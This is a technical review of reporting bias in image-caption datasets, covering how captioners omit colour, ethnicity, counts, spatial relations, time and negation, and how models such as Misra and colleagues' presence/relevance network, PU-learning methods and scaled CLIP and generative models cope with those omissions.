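White is the default in these captions partly because of who wrote them. Van Miltenburg and colleagues report that English-speaking annotators described a woman taking a photograph as Asian, while Chinese annotators called her middle-aged. Most COCO photos come from Europe and the United States, and Japanese workers captioning them for another project kept using words such as "foreign" until the organisers changed the guidelines to forbid them.

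The differences extend well beyond ethnicity. In *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) studied captions in seven languages for the same 3,600 photos, written by annotators who had all received the same instructions. Ye and colleagues translated the captions into English and extracted the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. On average, sets of captions that mixed three languages covered 46% more objects, 66% more relations and 67% more attributes than sets in a single language. Since the single-language sets also combined several captions, ordinary variation between captions can't account for the whole difference. The additions were often background objects or details such as colour and size. English captions covered the fewest objects, at 2.59 per photo, and Japanese captions the most, at 3.41.

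People who write in different languages usually also live in different places, so these figures can't separate the effect of language from that of culture or familiarity. In the study by van Miltenburg and colleagues, three Dutch workers recognised that a photo of a man by a pond was taken in Paris, and one of them named the Tuileries Garden. None of the German or American workers identified the place, though one American guessed the Washington Monument. Most described the man and the pond instead. They left out the location because they didn't know it, and a model can't distinguish this from leaving it out because it was obvious.

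Captions written by speakers of other languages can supply some of what English speakers leave out, though not what everyone takes for granted. Translating English captions doesn't have the same benefit. *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025) notes that developers often use machine translation when they lack captions by native speakers, and that the translations keep an English bias.

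### Naming everyone's ethnicity, or nobody's

The asymmetry would disappear if annotators named everyone's ethnicity or nobody's. Zhao and colleagues suggest naming nobody's, by explicitly telling annotators not to label gender or mention race. This prevents many bad guesses, but it also withholds information some readers want. They cite research in which blind people and people with low vision wanted image descriptions to include race in certain contexts.

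Requiring annotators to name everyone's ethnicity would fill in the missing information with guesses. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label the apparent race or ethnicity of people in the same 648 images. Their agreement was 0.654 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They often disagreed about who was white, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East or Southeast Asian. Even perfect agreement would show only how people look to others, which may not be how they identify.

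A narrower question can reduce the guesswork. Zhao and colleagues asked their workers to rate skin colour on a six-point scale and let them answer "unsure". Skin colour is at least visible, though Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it misses other aspects of race, including how people see themselves. Other datasets use labels that make clear they describe appearance. Girrbach and colleagues refer to "perceived" gender and race, and *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021), which relabelled people in Google's Open Images collection, uses the term "gender presentation".

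Girrbach and colleagues recommend that future datasets let people identify themselves wherever possible. This is practical when the people in the photos are volunteers, but nobody can ask the subjects of the 108 million web images in which the team labelled people.

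## Separating what is in a picture from what people mention: image tags and COCO captions

Anyone can check whether a web photo contains a bicycle, but not how a stranger in it identifies. Misra and colleagues used COCO's object labels to measure what its captions leave out, then built a classifier meant to learn from the captions alone which objects are present.

### Which objects people mention

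The classifier uses the 1,000 most common words in the captions. These words cover 73 of COCO's 80 object categories, counting synonyms such as "bike" and "bicycle" together. The model can't learn the other seven from these words, however often the objects appear.

For each of the 73 objects, Misra and colleagues calculated how often it was in a photo but missing from the captions. People mentioned the most under-reported object in only about half of the photos that contained it. One person leaves out more than this suggests, because an object counted as mentioned if any of a photo's five captions included it. If five captioners each decided independently and with the same probability, a 50% chance that at least one of them mentions the object would mean a chance of about 13% for each. In many of the 20 most under-reported categories, most of the objects that captioners left out were small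 or medium-sized.

Size is only part of the explanation. *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images* (Berg et al., 2012) used what people describe as a proxy for what they find important, and studied three kinds of influence on it: composition, such as an object's size and position; the category of the object or scene; and context, meaning how likely an attribute is for an object or an object for a scene. Context separates the yellow Vespa from the yellow bananas, because the colour is equally visible in both photos but only the Vespa could easily have been another colour.

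Berg and colleagues also built models to predict what people would describe in an image. Misra and colleagues wanted to work in the other direction, from the description to the image.

### One network with two heads

An ordinary classifier trained on captions has one output for each word and learns to predict whether people will mention it, so it gives "yellow" a low score for a photo of ripe bananas. Misra and colleagues split this output in two, using the identity that links mention to presence.

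A convolutional network first converts the image into numerical features. Two sets of output layers, called heads, both use these features. For each word, the presence head estimates the probability that it is true of the image. In the main version of the model, this head scores a 12 × 12 grid of regions, then combines the 144 scores into the probability that at least one region shows what the word describes.

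The relevance head uses features averaged over the whole image to score four joint outcomes: present and mentioned, present and unmentioned, absent and mentioned, and absent and unmentioned. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing the probability of "present and mentioned" by the total probability of "present" gives the probability that people mention something when it is present. The same calculation for "absent" gives the probability that they mention it when it is absent.

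Suppose that for a photo of yellow bananas and the word "yellow", the softmax gives 0.016 to "present and mentioned", 0.784 to "present and unmentioned", almost nothing to "absent and mentioned", and 0.2 to "absent and unmentioned". The two "present" outcomes total 0.8, so the probability of a mention given presence is 0.016 / 0.8, or 2%. The model then discards the 0.8 because the presence head estimates presence separately. If that estimate is 0.95, the predicted probability of a mention is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, plus a negligible amount for the case in which the bananas aren't yellow.

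Training compares only this final number with the captions and adjusts both heads and the shared network to reduce the error. Training uses no presence labels, so the model sums over both possibilities, present and absent. The COCO object labels are used only for testing. The presence head can therefore give "yellow" a high score on a photo whose captions omit it, as long as the relevance head gives it a low one.

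### What the starting point decides

The heads could also learn the opposite answer, because a presence of 0.02 and a relevance of 0.95 still multiply to 0.019, which fits the captions equally well. Misra and colleagues address this by fixing the relevance head to the identity for the first two of four epochs (passes through the training images). This gives a probability of one half to "present and mentioned", one half to "absent and unmentioned", and zero to the rest, which amounts to assuming that people mention everything present and nothing else. The presence head is therefore an ordinary classifier of mentions for the first half of training, and the relevance head begins to learn only afterwards.

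This makes the heads less likely to swap roles, because the presence head already holds what the network has learned about each word. But it doesn't determine how far their scores should then diverge. After two epochs, the presence score for "yellow" on bananas should be low, since few captions include the word. To be correct, the score must rise close to 1 while relevance falls by the same factor. The banana captions alone don't favor that change.

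The reason has to come from other photos, such as those of yellow Vespas, because the network uses the same presence head for "yellow" on every photo. It is probably easier for the network to learn one detector for everything yellow and leave the exceptions to the relevance head, which uses the whole scene. If so, the network's design matters at least as much as the identity start. Misra and colleagues report no run with a different start, so we can't tell how much each contributes. They also tried a simpler version in which both heads used the same whole-image features. It too predicted mentions better than its baseline, but they report presence results only for the version with regions.

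In *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels*, Sukhbaatar, Bruna and colleagues (2014) had assumed more explicitly that the probability of a true class receiving a given label is the same for every image. They added a layer holding these probabilities on top of an image classifier. They also started this layer at the identity, and warned that the classifier underneath could learn the labelling errors during that stage. Since infinitely many combinations of classifier and noise layer fit the labels, they added a penalty that pushes the layer away from the identity. Misra and colleagues describe no such penalty for their relevance head.

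Sukhbaatar and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind favours the true error rates, but only under strong assumptions, including that each label is more common for its own class than for any other. In practice they used a similar but simpler penalty. When they corrupted the labels on photos of house numbers, the layer learned error rates almost identical to the ones they had used.

### How well it works

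Misra and colleagues measured success by mean average precision. For each word, they ranked the test images by the model's score and computed the average precision, which is 100 if every image the word applies to ranks above every other image. They then averaged the results over all the words. Their baseline was an existing classifier, built by captioning researchers, with a single output per word.

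| Test | Baseline | Baseline with extra parameters | Presence score | Mention score | Trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of 1,000 COCO words | 34.0 | 33.8 | 35.1 | 36.3 | – |
| Presence of 73 COCO objects | 63.7 | – | 66.8 | 66.5 | 76.3 |
| 1,000 Flickr tags | 5.7 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 11.2 | – |

The results for mentions are convincing. Giving the baseline as many parameters as the new model didn't help, so the gain isn't just due to size. When the relevance head ignored the image and used a fixed rate for each word, the mention score reached only 34.3. Omission therefore depends on the picture, as Berg and colleagues' factors suggest. For example, the model gave fences high presence scores in several photos, but it gave a low mention score to a fence at a soccer game and a high one to a fence between a bear and a person. Supplying the mention scores to a captioning network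 also brought its captions closer to human ones, raising CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity, from 89.7 to 92.8.

The results for presence are weaker. The presence score closed about a quarter of the gap between the baseline and a classifier trained on the true labels, but the mention score from the same network was only 0.3 points lower (66.5 against 66.8). Misra and colleagues explain that people omit these 73 objects less often than the other words when the objects are large, which leaves less to correct. That is plausible, but it leaves individual examples as the best evidence for the presence head. They had no complete labels for colours, so they couldn't measure how often the presence head recognises that bananas are yellow.

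The largest relative gain was on Flickr, where Misra and colleagues trained on about 75,000 photos with 5 to 30 usable tags each and nearly doubled the baseline's score. They had only the users' own tags to test against, so the model had become better at predicting what people tag. The test couldn't show whether it had also become better at recognizing what was in the photos.

### Learning from positive examples only

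The same problem arises wherever people record what is true but not what is false. A medical record lists diagnosed diseases, and a patient without a diagnosis may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor. Statisticians call learning from such data positive-unlabelled learning, and *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys the field. The probability that a positive example gets a label is called its propensity score. For captions, this is the probability that people mention something that is present, which the relevance head estimates. The usual setting is slightly simpler than Misra and colleagues' model because it assumes that nobody labels something that isn't there.

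Many methods assume that every positive example has the same propensity, or chance of being labeled. Dividing the predicted probability of a label by that constant then gives the probability that the object is present. This changes the scores but not their order. Average precision depends only on the order, so it can't show whether the presence scores are at the right level. A model could have an average precision of 100 for bicycles even if it gave every photo half the correct probability of containing one. Similarly, a perfect ranking of bananas by yellowness wouldn't show what share of them are yellow.

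When propensities differ but are known, weighting corrects for them. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, reason that a labelled example with a propensity of 2% stands for 50 positive examples, 49 of them unlabelled. The same correction turned 18 "yellow" captions into 900 yellow bananas. Their method also subtracts the other 882 yellow bananas from the 982 photos without the word, leaving 100 negatives.

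Learning the propensities from the same data requires a restriction. Bekker and colleagues let the propensity depend on fewer attributes than presence does, for instance because the labeller couldn't see some of them. The two heads of Misra and colleagues' model share one network and both use the whole image, so the model has no such restriction.

Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, simulated 4,000 patients with four features. Two features determined who would develop a condition, and the other two determined how soon doctors would diagnose it. Half of those with the condition were still undiagnosed when the study ended. They scored each model by the probability that it ranked a patient with the condition above one without it. A model trained on who truly had the condition scored 0.90, and so did Bekker and colleagues' method when its propensity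 model used only the two features that affected diagnosis. When the propensity model and the model of the condition both used all four features, the method averaged 0.57, well below the 0.81 from treating undiagnosed patients as healthy. The two models had tended to swap roles, so that the propensity model captured who had the condition.

Bekker and colleagues also start their classifier by treating unlabelled examples as negative, which is nearly the same as an identity start. If Weng and Engelhard kept that step, it didn't prevent the swap. Four simulated features differ greatly from photographs, where a detector for yellow has an obvious simple form, but the result is a reason not to rely on the starting point alone.

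### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still model omission explicitly, though much of this work is outside image captioning. *PUe* (2026) weights positive examples by the inverse of their estimated propensity, or chance of being labelled, and normalises the weights. In search ranking, a user may not click a good result because it was too far down the page. "Two-tower" models therefore use one network for the relevance of a result and another for the chance that the user looked at it. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) cites earlier work showing that click data can separate the two only if documents have changed places often enough to link all the positions. The equivalent for captions would be to have people describe the same photos under conditions that change what they mention.

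Research on image labels has mostly focused on an extreme case, in which each training image is labelled with only one of the objects it contains. Researchers usually create such data by deleting labels from a complete set. Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, chose which label to keep at random, but acknowledged that real annotators probably favour familiar or prominent objects. Arroyo, Perona and Cole (2023), in *Understanding Label Bias in Single Positive Multi-Label Learning*, used COCO to test the effect of such preferences. Compared with random deletion, making larger objects more likely to keep their labels reduced mean average precision by 7.3 points, averaged over four training methods. Favouring objects near the centre reduced it by only 1.4 points. The number of labels was the same each time, so the drops came from which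 objects were labelled.

The omitted objects look different from the labelled ones, which is part of the difficulty. A handbag that is the main subject of a photo is large and clear, while one on a passer-by's shoulder may be a few dark pixels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *One Coin Has Two Sides* that labels missing for this reason tend to belong to categories that are harder to recognise. If annotators never label the small handbags, a propensity score can't fully correct for this, because there are no labelled examples of them to reweight.

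Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Beyond the Obvious*, try to find the missing examples. Their method, CoST, builds an average representation of each category from the images labelled with it. It builds a second one from images in which an earlier copy of the model suspects the category is present and CLIP agrees. If an image resembles the second average for some category but not the first, CoST raises its training target for that category. It doesn't treat the category as certainly present, which is sensible, because only about 17% of the extra categories it picks out in this way are really there. (Random picks would be right 1.5% of the time.)

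When only the largest object in each COCO image was labelled, ordinary training scored 46.1 and CoST scored 58.4, which was 3.9 points higher than the best earlier method. Training on complete labels scored 79.2, so CoST closed a little over a third of the gap caused by the missing labels.

CLIP learned from captions that also omit things, so using it to look for unmentioned objects might seem circular. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) tries to stop such models from concentrating on a single object. In CoST, however, the CLIP check contributes little to this result. Without it, the score in a single run was 58.7 instead of 58.8.

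CoST also benefits from complete labels, which a developer with only human tags wouldn't have. Jin and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training images with these labels and used them to decide which stage of training to keep.

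## Counting, position, time and negation in web captions, and whether scale helps

Object labels can show that captioners left out a fence or a handbag, but they are less help with information that isn't an object, such as how many people are in a photo, which animal is on the left, what is about to happen, or what is missing. Kamath and colleagues studied these four kinds of information, which they call counting, spatial reasoning, temporal reasoning and negation. They measured how rarely each appears in the training data of three families of vision-language models, then tested whether more data, larger models or captions from other languages made up for the omission. They conclude that scale can't overcome it, but the evidence is strong for one kind of model and much weaker for the others.

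### Why captioners skip all four

People usually describe the position of a smaller or more movable thing relative to a larger one, so "a poster above a bed" sounds more natural than "a bed under a poster". When a cat is to the left of a dog, neither is the obvious reference point because they are too similar in size, and "left of" also depends on a viewpoint, so most people just name both animals.

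Counting takes effort, and most readers would be just as happy with "a group of cats" as with "six cats". Statements about time tend to be either too obvious or too speculative. Under a photo of a boy throwing a ball, nobody needs to read that the ball will come down, and nobody can know whether it will break a window. The list of things a photo doesn't contain is endless, and adding "there are no parrots" to a caption for a dog and a cat would imply that someone had expected parrots. Kamath and colleagues also cite research showing that people process negative statements more slowly than positive ones.

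### How rare they are in training data

OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP trained on LAION, a public collection of web images paired with their alt-text (the text attached to an image on a web page). The largest version that Kamath and colleagues examined, LAION-2B, has about two billion pairs. They also examined the training data of LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, two generative models that answer questions about images in words. These datasets are far smaller and mix several sources, including human annotations and, for LLaVA-1.5, a large amount of text written by OpenAI's GPT-4.

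The search used a short list of keywords: "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" for position, "before" and "after" for time, the numbers from two to ten as words or digits, and "not" or "n't" for negation. Many matches are irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25" or "right of way", so Kamath and colleagues checked 100 matches by hand for each kind of information in each dataset, to see whether the text expressed that information and the image showed it. They then scaled down the totals by the share of matches that passed. In LAION, for example, 8.8% of captions contain one of the numbers, but only about a fifth of those use the number to count something visible, which leaves 1.7%. The table gives these estimates, with the share of raw keyword matches in brackets.

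| Training data | Position | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1.7% (8.8%) | 0.1% (0.8%) | 0.2% (0.9%) |
| COCO captions | 3.7% (3.7%) | 10.4% (10.8%) | 0.1% (0.2%) | 0.1% (0.2%) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% (5.8%) | 6.0% (12.4%) | 1.4% (5.2%) | 0.6% (1.7%) |
| Molmo | 2.2% (3.3%) | 16.8% (28.8%) | 3.2% (6.0%) | 0.3% (2.9%) |

By comparison, the single word "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION captions, about thirty times the estimate for all four position phrases together.

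The estimates are rough. With 100 samples, the 1.7% for counting in LAION could easily be anywhere from 1.0% to 2.4%. The keyword list also omits common terms such as "next to" and "behind". Kamath and colleagues left out "on" because in LAION it nearly always belongs to phrases like "on sale" or "on January 28". They checked samples for missed synonyms, but the true share of captions that give a position is probably somewhat higher than the table's figure.

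The table also shows how often captions mention something, but not how often the images contain it. A product photo of one shoe has no second object, so its caption has no relative position to leave out. Kamath and colleagues noticed a similar problem with numbers when they collected new captions for 100 COCO photos. Most of the counts in those captions were "two", partly because few of the photos showed more than two of anything. Some of the shortage of larger numbers therefore comes from what people photograph rather than from what they leave out of captions.

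The LLaVA-1.5 data shows that having a model, in this case GPT-4, write the text doesn't remove the problem. GPT-4 was instructed to include object counts and relative positions, and the matching keywords appear more often than in COCO. But many of the statements are wrong, such as those that say "left of" when the object is on the right. Only 6.0% of the LLaVA data includes a correct count of something visible, compared with 10.4% of COCO captions, whose writers weren't instructed to count. Negation and time, which GPT-4 wasn't instructed to include, remained rare. GPT-4 learned to write mainly from human text, so it unsurprisingly leaves out much the same things. The wrong counts are arguably worse than missing ones, because a model trained on them learns something false.

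### Four tests and their results

Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing benchmarks to find out what models had learned. In each, the model has to pick the right description of an image.

The spatial test uses 412 photos of pairs of household objects from What'sUp. Each photo has four possible captions, which use "on", "under", "left of" and "right of", so chance is 25%. The counting test uses 507 images from CountBench, with captions reduced to phrases such as "3 light bulbs". The answers run from 2 to 10, so chance is 11.1%. The negation test uses 800 cropped objects. For each one, the model must choose the attribute the object does not have from four captions of the form "a photo of a [object] that is not [attribute]", so chance is 25%. The temporal test has 200 items, each with one caption that places the photo before an event and one that places it after, so chance is 50%. Pairs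 of expert annotators scored 100% on all four tests.

| Model | Position | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 (small) | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 (large) | 28.4 | 59.0 | 12.7 | 52.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 37.6 | 47.3 | 33.4 | 72.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-O | 75.5 | 77.5 | 38.4 | 78.0 |
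| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 98.5 | 84.6 | 46.4 | 81.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

The OpenCLIP models score close to chance on position and time, and well below it on negation because they ignore the word "not". They do much better on counting, which is also by far the most common of the four in LAION. Some of that success may come from memorization, since the CountBench images and their original captions came from LAION. Rewriting the captions reduces this risk but can't eliminate it.

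Kamath and colleagues see a correlation between how often each kind of information appears in the training data and how well the models do. The correlation is clear for negation, where LAION, LLaVA and Molmo rank in the same order in both tables. It fails for position, where LLaVA's data contains about twice as much spatial language as Molmo's (4.7% against 2.2%), but even the larger LLaVA model scores 14 points below the weaker Molmo model. It also fails for time, where Molmo does better than LLaVA with half the share of temporal language. One likely reason is that Molmo's training data also includes object coordinates, which teach a model where things are without using any of the keywords. With only three datasets, and models that differ in more than their data, the correlation is weak evidence on its own.

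### More captions, larger models and more languages

The scaling study is better controlled. Kamath and colleagues ran the four tests on 32 OpenCLIP models, which varied in size, in the amount of LAION data (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion captioned images) and in how many examples they processed during training (3, 13 or 34 billion, including repeats). They plotted each model's error against the computing power used to train it. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, error falls steeply as computing power increases. The four tests behave differently:

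- On position, error doesn't fall at all, and the points are too scattered for a curve to fit them well.
- On counting, error does fall, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.
- On negation, error falls very slightly and remains at about 87%.
- On time, there is no improvement.

Varying only the amount of data, or only the size of the model, gave the same trends.

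Matching people is a hard standard here because it means zero error, and the straight lines fitted to plots of this kind never reach zero on any task. The flat curves for position and time are more informative. If spatial phrases are equally common throughout LAION, going from 80 million images to 2 billion raised the number of captions containing one from roughly 80,000 to 2 million. This 25-fold increase made no visible difference, so a shortage of examples can't fully explain OpenCLIP's results. Kamath and colleagues suggest that captions usually name the main objects before giving their positions, and that a contrastive model can match the caption to its image from the objects alone.

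*CountVideoBench* (2026) makes a stronger claim about counting, describing the image-text pairs used to train such models as essentially no supervision for how many things there are. That seems overstated, because at the estimated rate LAION-2B still has more than 30 million captions with a correct count, and OpenCLIP's counting did improve with scale.

Captions in other languages may also supply missing information. Ye and colleagues found that captions in a mixture of languages mentioned more objects and relations than captions in one language. Building on that work, Nguyen and colleagues in 2024 translated non-English web captions into English and added them to the training data of a contrastive model, which improved its image classification. Kamath and colleagues used their tests to compare this model with the OpenCLIP model of the same design trained on LAION's English captions.

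| Captions | Position | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| With translations added | 27.4 | 23.3 | 15.5 | 51.5 |

From these scores they conclude that speakers of all languages omit these kinds of information. That may well be true, but the scores are weak evidence for it. The differences on position and time are small enough to be chance on tests of this size, and both models score near the bottom of the scale. The slight rise on negation probably isn't an improvement, because a model that ignores "not" scores higher when it gets worse at recognising attributes. Only the 20-point drop in counting is large, and some of it could come from CountBench's overlap with LAION. A direct test would be to count number words and spatial phrases in the original captions, language by language, before translation.

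### Why "black" is easier to learn than "before"

A model that has learned "black" from captions of shoes can recognise it on a horse. Kamath and colleagues contrast this with "before", which has no constant appearance. A photo taken before a game might show players stretching, while one taken before an exam might show students with their notes. Learning from one helps little with the other, so a model needs examples for each kind of event, but only 0.2% of LAION captions provide any.

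This account is convincing for time but less so for position. A cup to the left of a plate and a dog to the left of a cat have an obvious visual similarity, at least if "left" means the viewer's left. Three light bulbs and three cats have something in common too. By the same reasoning, a model should be able to learn "left of" and "three" from the captions that mention them and apply them elsewhere. Colour words are also far more common than spatial phrases in LAION, so frequency could explain part of their advantage.

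Later experiments suggest that position does transfer once a model gets clear examples. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, trained nine small open models on a handful of artificial scenes, all showing the same pair of objects in different positions. They adjusted only the language half of each model and left the part that processes images unchanged. Scores on What'sUp rose by up to 68 points, although its photos show quite different objects. (Their scoring was strict, requiring the right answer in every possible order of the options.)

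Ma and colleagues argue that the original failures have little to do with missing information about the image. In the cases they studied most closely, a model could reliably identify whether an object was on the left or the right, but switched to "behind" whenever that was a third option. Adding an irrelevant word such as "violin" had much less effect. Even when the model answered wrongly, a simple classifier could read the correct position from its internal activity 99.8% of the time. These 55 cases were the most extreme they could find, so they don't show how common the problem is. But LLaVA-1.5 7B, which scored 37.6 on Kamath and colleagues' four-way spatial test, was among the models with such cases. Some of its errors on that test may therefore reflect how it chose between spatial words rather than missing information about where things were.

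Reading a position from a model's internal activity can also mislead. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the image replaced by a plain grey one. On left and right, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 49.4%, so the model had been using the picture. On above and below, it mostly defaulted to "above" whatever the picture showed, yet a classifier applied to its internal activity still got 94% right. That default could come from reporting bias, if people usually write "the poster above the bed" rather than "the bed below the poster".

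### How far the claim about scale holds

The 32 models in the scaling study all belong to one contrastive family, and Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that such trends can break down at much larger scales. Their results for generative models are less discouraging. LLaVA-1.5 improved from 37.6 to 61.7 on the spatial test when it grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters. Both versions were trained on the same images and annotations, so the larger one must have learned more from them or benefited more from its language model. Larger language models had also recovered the colours that writers leave out. But on the other three tests, the larger LLaVA gained at most two points, and it lost five on negation.

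The two versions of Molmo, which have the same size and image training data but different language models, differ by 12 points on position. How well a generative model handles words such as "left" evidently depends in large part on the text its language model was trained on, which keyword counts in image datasets don't cover.

By 2024 some models had nearly solved the spatial test. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5, ahead of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro at 92.0, and Qwen2-VL scored 98.3 with 7 billion parameters. These scores are hard to explain by model size. They fit Kamath and colleagues' view that the right data matters more, but they don't confirm it, because the developers haven't said what data they used. Kamath and colleagues also found that annotators supply all four kinds of information when the instructions ask for them.

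The study establishes that adding more alt-text, up to two billion images, barely improved a contrastive model's handling of position or time. The results are mixed on whether scale helps generative models.

### Counting in 2026

The models in the study are two or more years old, and newer ones count much better. In February, the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) reported CountBench scores of 97.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 96.5% for Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and 88.9% for GPT-5. Open models have improved without getting much bigger. On a version of the same test, *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports 42.2% for LLaVA-1.5 7B and 88.0% for the similarly sized Qwen3-VL-8B. Better data or training must account for most of that difference.

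Larger numbers of objects are still difficult for models to count in real photos. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on photos of 2 to 10 objects and on photos of 8 to 80. The best score was 92.2% on the first set, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 52.0% on the second, from Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the models counted plain black dots instead, all nine were almost always right with up to three dots. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the exact count at least 80% of the time for up to about 150 dots, while Grok 4.20 did so only for up to three.

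Kamath and colleagues found that models count small numbers better, and that small numbers are more common in captions. But captioners who write "a crowd" instead of "37 people" don't fully explain the results for large numbers. A model that can count 150 dots has the concept of 37. It has more trouble finding every object in a busy photo where things overlap or are partly hidden, which people also find hard.

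Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026) uses practical questions, such as how many capsules remain in a blister pack. Roboflow sells computer-vision software and has no obvious reason to choose easy examples. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8%, Gemini 4 Neon 92.3% and GPT-6.2 Sol 90.1%. The scores suggest the test has only about 74 questions, too few to separate the leaders. The gap between the top two is less than one question.

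### Position in 2026

The best current models can also tell left from right. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder than What'sUp by describing a movement, such as sliding an object 20 centimetres to one side, and asking where the object would end up relative to another. GPT-6 Astra answered 98.0% of the left and right questions correctly in simulated rooms and 95.0% in real photos of tabletops. Human participants scored 86.7% on both, though they gave few answers. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 77.3% and 52.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. On simpler left and right questions, *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 96.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from only 12 cases.

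Left and right still seem harder for models than some other relations. Kamath and colleagues found that models struggled more with them than with "on" and "under", and attributed this to captioners avoiding an ambiguous pair of words. In *SpatialChain* (2026), Claude 4.6 answered 76% of "left of" questions and 83% of "right of" questions correctly, against 93% for "in front of". That difference may have another cause, because a model can sometimes guess which object is in front from what the objects are, without examining the picture closely.

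Models do much worse when a question depends on getting the scene's three-dimensional layout right. In *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 92.8% on relative position but 27.4% on distance. *Same Space or Not* (2026) tests models on four views of a scene, one of which contradicts the others. GPT-6 Astra Pro identified the contradictory view 39.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for people. It detected the change in 92.1% of cases where two objects had swapped places, but in only 7.2% of cases where one object had been rotated.

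Captions almost never give distances or the direction an object is facing, so reporting bias could contribute to these failures. But words such as "between" and "fits" don't seem to be the difficulty. Dan (2026), in *CueClash*, made artificial scenes in which the flat picture is misleading half the time. In one, a cube looks too wide to pass through a gap only because it is closer to the camera. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored between 76% and 86% overall, and all did worse when the picture was misleading. GPT-5.5's accuracy dropped from 96% to 61% on the middle of three difficulty levels. When Dan gave the models the objects' coordinates and a definition of each relation, they answered 99% to 100% correctly.

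More thinking time can help as much as a new model. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on a similar conflict between a flat picture and the scene it shows, and accuracy rose from 61.3% by default to 95.3% with reasoning switched on. The OpenCLIP curves don't cover this form of scale, because it adds computing power when the model answers rather than when it trains.

Targeted training data also helps, within limits. Liu and colleagues generated 420,000 questions from simulated rooms, where software records the position of every object and can supply details that captioners leave out. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on these questions raised its average score in new simulated rooms from 46.9% to 76.3%, well above GPT-6 Astra's 60.2%. On real photos, its average rose from 42.7% to 59.6%, still far below Astra's 89.9%. Its accuracy on counting questions about real photos fell from 38.2% to 29.5%,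 even though the simulated data included counting.

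## Negation: are the captions at fault, or the training objective?

OpenCLIP scores about 12% on the negation test, where guessing would give 25%. Kamath and colleagues found that a model's score on "not" captions, including OpenCLIP's, is roughly 100 minus its score at recognising the attributes. The model gets an item right when it fails to recognise the attribute. They found the same pattern when they negated whole objects.

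In an invented test item, a cropped photo shows a red, shiny, parked car, and a model must choose the true caption from "a car that is not red", "not shiny", "not parked" and "not wooden". Only the last is true. A model that ignores the word "not" will choose red, shiny or parked, because those words describe the car, and will get the item right only if it mistakes the car for a wooden one. If it picks a true attribute 88% of the time when the captions don't contain "not", it will score 12% when they do, and it would score zero if it recognised attributes perfectly.

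The score shows that the models ignore the word, but not why. Negation is so rare in LAION that they may have seen too few examples, or the training objective may have given them no reason to use the word even when it appeared in a caption. If a shortage of examples is the only problem, adding captions with negation should fix it.

### NegBench and thirty million new captions

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues tried this in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025). They first built a larger test, NegBench, with 79,000 examples from photos, videos and chest X-rays. For each image, they listed some things that are present and some that are plausible but absent. Where a dataset had no object labels, they used object-detection software to check that the things listed as absent were not in the image.

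The retrieval task starts with an ordinary caption and adds a sentence such as "There is no bicycle in the image." A language model rewords the result, and the model being tested has to find the matching image. In the multiple-choice task, the model picks the one true caption out of four. The captions follow three patterns: the image includes A, it does not include B, or it includes A but not B.

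On COCO photos, CLIP scored 39.2% on multiple choice, where guessing gives 25%. That average combines very different results for affirmative and negated captions. On VOC2007, another set of everyday photos, CLIP answered 82% of the questions correctly when the right caption was affirmative and 3% when it was a plain negation. A false negation names something that is in the photo, so a model that ignores "not" scores it higher than the true one. Increasing the model's size from 86 million to 632 million parameters didn't help.

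Alhamoud and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP (trained it further) on new captions for about 10 million web images. A language model wrote the captions, and detection software checked which objects were present. One set had about 30 million captions that mention absent objects, and the team trained CLIP on these with the ordinary contrastive loss. A second set gave each image one true caption and three false ones, and the model had to pick the true one. Such false captions are called hard negatives because their similarity to the true caption makes them hard to rule out. The retrieval columns show how often the right photo was among the top five.

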